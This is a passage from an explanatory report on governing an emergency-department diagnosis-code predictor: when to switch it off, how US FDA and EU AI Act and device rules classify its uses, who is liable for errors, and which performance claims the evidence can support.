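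The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported that there were too many. Based on averages across the 24 hospitals, the 1.5-times rule would have triggered at the end of the third week, when the share of patients with alerts had risen from 9% to 15%. The rule would have been only slightly faster than the nurses, so the senior nurse or physician on duty should be able to switch the output off without waiting for a committee or a statistical test.

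The hospital does not have to suspend the whole model. If reviewers find a problem with its stroke predictions, the hospital can hide the stroke alerts and any symptom codes, such as dizziness, that might falsely reassure staff. If only the probabilities have drifted, it may be enough to recalibrate the model on recent visits, preferably from days when its output was hidden.

### Working without the model

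When the model is switched off, the screen should say "predictions off", because staff might take an empty space to mean that the model found nothing dangerous. Nurses continue to assign acuity levels with the ESI, and the rules for electrocardiograms and other urgent tests stay in force. Managers can plan staffing from the number of patients on the same weekday in recent weeks.

If the model is suspended, a nurse should first recheck every patient in the department whose place in the queue or treatment area depended on a prediction, starting with those in the fast track. The days with hidden output give staff regular practice at working without the model, so a suspension shouldn't be the first time anyone has to do so.

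The model can keep running silently during the suspension so the analyst can compare its predictions with the codes that arrive later. The monthly review group should restore the output only when it knows the cause, the repaired version has met the original limits on visits not used in the repair, and a named physician has signed the decision.

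## Which rules apply, and what may be claimed?

Regulators in the US and the EU start from a product's intended use, the purpose its developer states. The same trained model can therefore be office software in one product and a medical device in another. Advertising counts as evidence of intended use, so a developer who writes "predicts the diagnosis" in a brochure may bring a staffing tool under medical device law.

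### One model, three products

Suppose a company builds three products on the 50-category code predictor. The first adds up the afternoon patients' fracture probabilities to give the radiography manager an expected number of fractures. The second shows a physician a list of likely codes for one patient. The third reorders the waiting room queue so that patients with worrying predictions go first.

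Boughorbel and colleagues proposed their model for planning staff and managing demand, the same kind of use as the fracture forecast. They also mention an interest in patient triage. A company that copied that phrase into its sales material would be describing the waiting-room product, which faces much stricter rules.

Hospitals can also change what the software is used for. If nurses can see the individual probabilities behind a staffing total and start calling patients in order of probability, they are using the software for triage, whatever the company intended.

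### The FDA's four tests

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. In 2016 Congress removed five categories of software from the legal definition of a device. One is administrative support for a health facility, which probably includes staffing forecasts. Another is decision support for clinicians, but only if it passes four tests. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on January 29, explains how the agency applies these tests. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates which products the agency intends to pursue.

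1. **The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.** Vital signs taken once at triage generally pass. Hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate count as a pattern, so a developer who reran the predictor on repeated measurements could turn it into a device. Adding the raw electrocardiogram, as Lopez Alcaraz and colleagues did, would have the same effect.
2. **It must work from medical information.** Symptoms and blood pressure results qualify.
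3. **It must offer a health professional recommendations without directing their judgement.** A list of possible diagnoses passes. A single diagnosis normally fails.
4. **The professional must be able to check the basis of the recommendation, and must not rely mainly on the software.**

The FDA makes an exception to the third test. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other three tests. One of its examples, which is close to a code predictor, is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may name just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Ruth's top code, R07, had a probability of 0.46, so the alternatives together were more likely. A product that showed her physician only R07 would not fit the exception, but one that listed R07, R06 and other possibilities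 would pass the third test.

The fourth test is the hardest for a triage tool to pass. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails it because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. The agency also warns that people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry.

FDA staff said in a March 11 town hall, transcribed as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software is not a device merely because it is used in acute care or makes a prediction about the next 24 hours. The agency asks whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

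That leaves some room for a list that a physician reads at a desk, but little for software that orders a queue. For example, the FDA would not pursue a tool that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it would pursue one for acute back pain from injury or another emergency. At triage, nobody knows which kind of back pain the man with the torn aorta has. A developer can't limit a triage tool to patients who aren't urgent, because triage is how staff find out who is urgent.

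| Output | Who sees it | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of fractures this afternoon | Radiography manager | Not a device |
| Several possible diagnoses, with the reasons for each | Physician with time to check them | Not a device, if it passes the fourth test |
| One predicted code | Physician | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if no other diagnosis is plausible |
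| Alert for a possible stroke or sepsis | Nurse or physician | Device |
| Order of the waiting room | Triage nurse | Device, because some of the patients need urgent care |
| Predicted code on a check-in screen | Patient | Device, because the user is not a health professional |

Even the physician's list needs good documentation. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the data and the test results in plain language, and that the software flag missing values. One of the FDA's examples was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites but fails the fourth test, because the clinician could not see which inputs the software had used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what had most influenced the recommendation. The 2023 model comes from one hospital, and it turns a complaint into lists of numbers that would mean nothing to a physician. Its developers would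 need another way to show why it predicted a particular code.

### What device status involves

A developer whose software is a device may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it, and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Hospitals also have reporting duties. A developer who is unsure which rules apply can ask the FDA formally, through a 513(g) request, or discuss the product with the agency first.

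If the software is not a device, the FDA doesn't review it, so the hospital has to judge the evidence, choose the thresholds, train staff and watch for errors.

Models that a hospital builds for its own patients don't fit this system well. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

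FDA staff said at the town hall that a predictor built on a language model could pass the fourth test if it lets the clinician check the basis of its recommendation. In August the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper that asks for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI but creates no duties. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Software that reordered the queue by itself would rank higher on both than software that gave a physician a list to read.

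### The US transparency rule ends on December 28

Hospitals need certified electronic health record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so companies that sell it have it certified under a programme of the US health department. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to manage the tool's risks and give users 31 facts about it, including who built and paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Both duties end on December 28, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

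The change is part of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from the department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. In *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, Pennic (2026) reports an expected saving of $1.55 billion.

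Nonalgorithmic points out that the main readers of such a description are the hospital staff who decide whether to buy a tool and who check it afterwards. The office is probably right that a nurse on a night shift doesn't read it, but these staff need to know that a code predictor learned from billing codes and can predict only 50 categories, which the triage screen doesn't show. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the requirement.

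Even before the repeal, the duty covered only tools that a company supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so a predictor that a hospital built itself would not have come with the 31 facts.

Starting December 28, a hospital that wants this information has to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. The federal rule against discrimination in health care still applies, so the hospital also needs error rates for different patient groups, which the 2023 paper doesn't report.

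### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that prioritizes emergency patients by predicted diagnosis code is therefore high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of its accuracy.

A staffing forecast probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems that serve only purposes such as service efficiency.

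The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, so lawmakers postponed them. The amendments entered into force six days before the deadline, on July 27, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

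- December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, including triage.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

A triage predictor could belong in both groups, so its developer should plan for the earlier date. Systems already on the market get a grace period, which they lose if their design changes significantly. If retraining counts as a significant change, a model that needs updating every few months could lose its grace period.

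Once the duties apply, the developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep technical records, write clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The training data must suit the place where the system will run. A developer with data only from Boston would have to show that the model works for patients in Lyon, where nurses write in French and coders follow different rules.

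The hospital must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. It must also tell patients about the system, so a patient in Ruth's position would learn that software had helped decide her place in the queue. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) identifies this duty to tell patients as Article 26(11).

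Parts of the Act already affect hospitals. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, whereas the Act originally required them to ensure it. The July amendments also let hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A hospital could use this provision to check whether misleading oxygen readings cause more errors for patients with darker skin.

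Medical device law applies separately and is already in force. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is a device, and its class depends on the harm a wrong decision could do. Most such software is in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess software in any of these classes before it is sold. A missed aortic dissection can kill, so on the plain wording a predictor that influences who gets a chest scan could fall in class III. The European Commission proposed revising the regulation in December 2025, so developers should check which version applies when they seek approval.

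A hospital that makes software only for its own patients has fewer regulatory requirements to meet, but it must document the design and justify why no equivalent product on the market would be suitable. The Commission can lift individual AI Act requirements for products whose safety law gives equal protection, so some of the overlap between the two laws may disappear.

### Who answers for an error?

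None of these rules determines who compensates an injured patient, such as the woman whose stroke made her dizzy. The model predicted R42 (dizziness), the nurse sent her to the fast track, and she went home untreated.

In the US, state law governs most such cases. A court would ask whether the nurse and the clinician acted as reasonable colleagues would have in their place. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and may also be liable for its own decisions, such as switching on a tool without testing it locally. The developer could be liable if the product was defective or if its claims were misleading. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so it is unclear how they would divide liability. The hospital and the developer can agree by contract which of them bears the cost, but they normally can't take away the patient's right to sue.

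The FDA's fourth test tends to leave responsibility with clinicians, because software is exempt from device rules on the assumption that a professional reviews each recommendation and makes the decision. The experiments on wrong advice give reason to doubt that assumption. A hospital that tells nurses to use a predictor should state in writing that it takes responsibility when they follow its predictions as instructed.

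In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient must show that a defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes of purpose, so a hospital that used a staffing forecast to decide which patients are seen first would take on the developer's duties for a high-risk system.

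Any case will depend on records, wherever it is heard. For each prediction, the hospital should store the model version, the inputs, what appeared on the screen, who saw it and what they did. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Medicare's pilot of AI for approving treatments, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Without a record of both decisions, nobody could tell how often the reviewers had disagreed with the software.

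### Five claims and the evidence they need

The last column of this table gives wording that a developer of the 2023 model could defend today.

| Claim | Evidence that would justify it | Wording the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| "96% AUC" | Results from other hospitals for each dangerous diagnosis, with calibration, missed cases and false alarms at the cutoff in use | "In tests on stored visits to one Boston hospital, limited to the 50 most common code categories, the average AUC was 0.96, precision was 74% and recall was 50%." |
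| "Predicts the diagnosis" | Agreement with clinicians who reviewed the whole record and later visits, for everyone who arrived | "Estimates which of 50 common categories will contain the first-listed diagnosis code." |
| "Matches physicians at triage" | A blinded comparison with emergency physicians who had the same records, with the acceptable difference set in advance | "We have not compared this model with physicians." |
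| "Supports nurses" | A trial in which nurses decide better or faster with the tool than without it, including when its prediction is wrong | "Shows a predicted code after the nurse has chosen an acuity level. We have not measured its effect on nurses' decisions." |
| "Safe" | A controlled trial that rules out a meaningful increase in missed diagnoses and delays, followed by monitoring | "We have tested this model only on stored records, not in patient care." |

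The AUC figure is correct, but it misleads without the recall beside it, and "96% accurate" would be false.

The o1 study tested a different model from the developer's, on a fuller triage record, so its result does not support the developer's claim about physicians.

"Matches" also needs more evidence than a test that finds no significant difference, because a small study can miss a large gap. Suppose the developer decides that being up to 5 percentage points worse than physicians is acceptable, and that both are really right for 60% of patients. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points, with a 5% risk of a false conclusion, the study needs

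(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 1,190

patients in each group. It would need fewer if the model and the physicians assessed the same patients and tended to be right about the same ones. The result would still say little about rare dangerous diagnoses, which need their own comparison.

To say that a code predictor "supports nurses" is to make a claim about its effect on their work. The 2023 model can't help nurses assign the acuity level, their main decision at triage, because it needs that level as an input. A company selling a code predictor also can't use the TriageGO results as evidence for its own product.

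"Safe" is the hardest claim to justify because serious harm is rare. If a pilot of 600 visits finds no serious harm from the tool, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, because the upper end of the 95% range is roughly 3/*n* when there are no events in *n* cases. That is more than the 0.3% of emergency patients whom the AHRQ review estimated to suffer serious harm from all diagnostic errors together. To rule out a rate above 1 in 3,000, the hospital would need about 9,000 visits with no serious harm from the tool, and reviewers able to recognise such harm. After the 600-visit pilot, a developer could write "no serious harm found in 600 reviewed visits, which does not exclude a rate of up to 1 in 200".

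Non-device status is not evidence of safety either, because it means the FDA has not examined the software. Every claim should also specify the model version and the test population.
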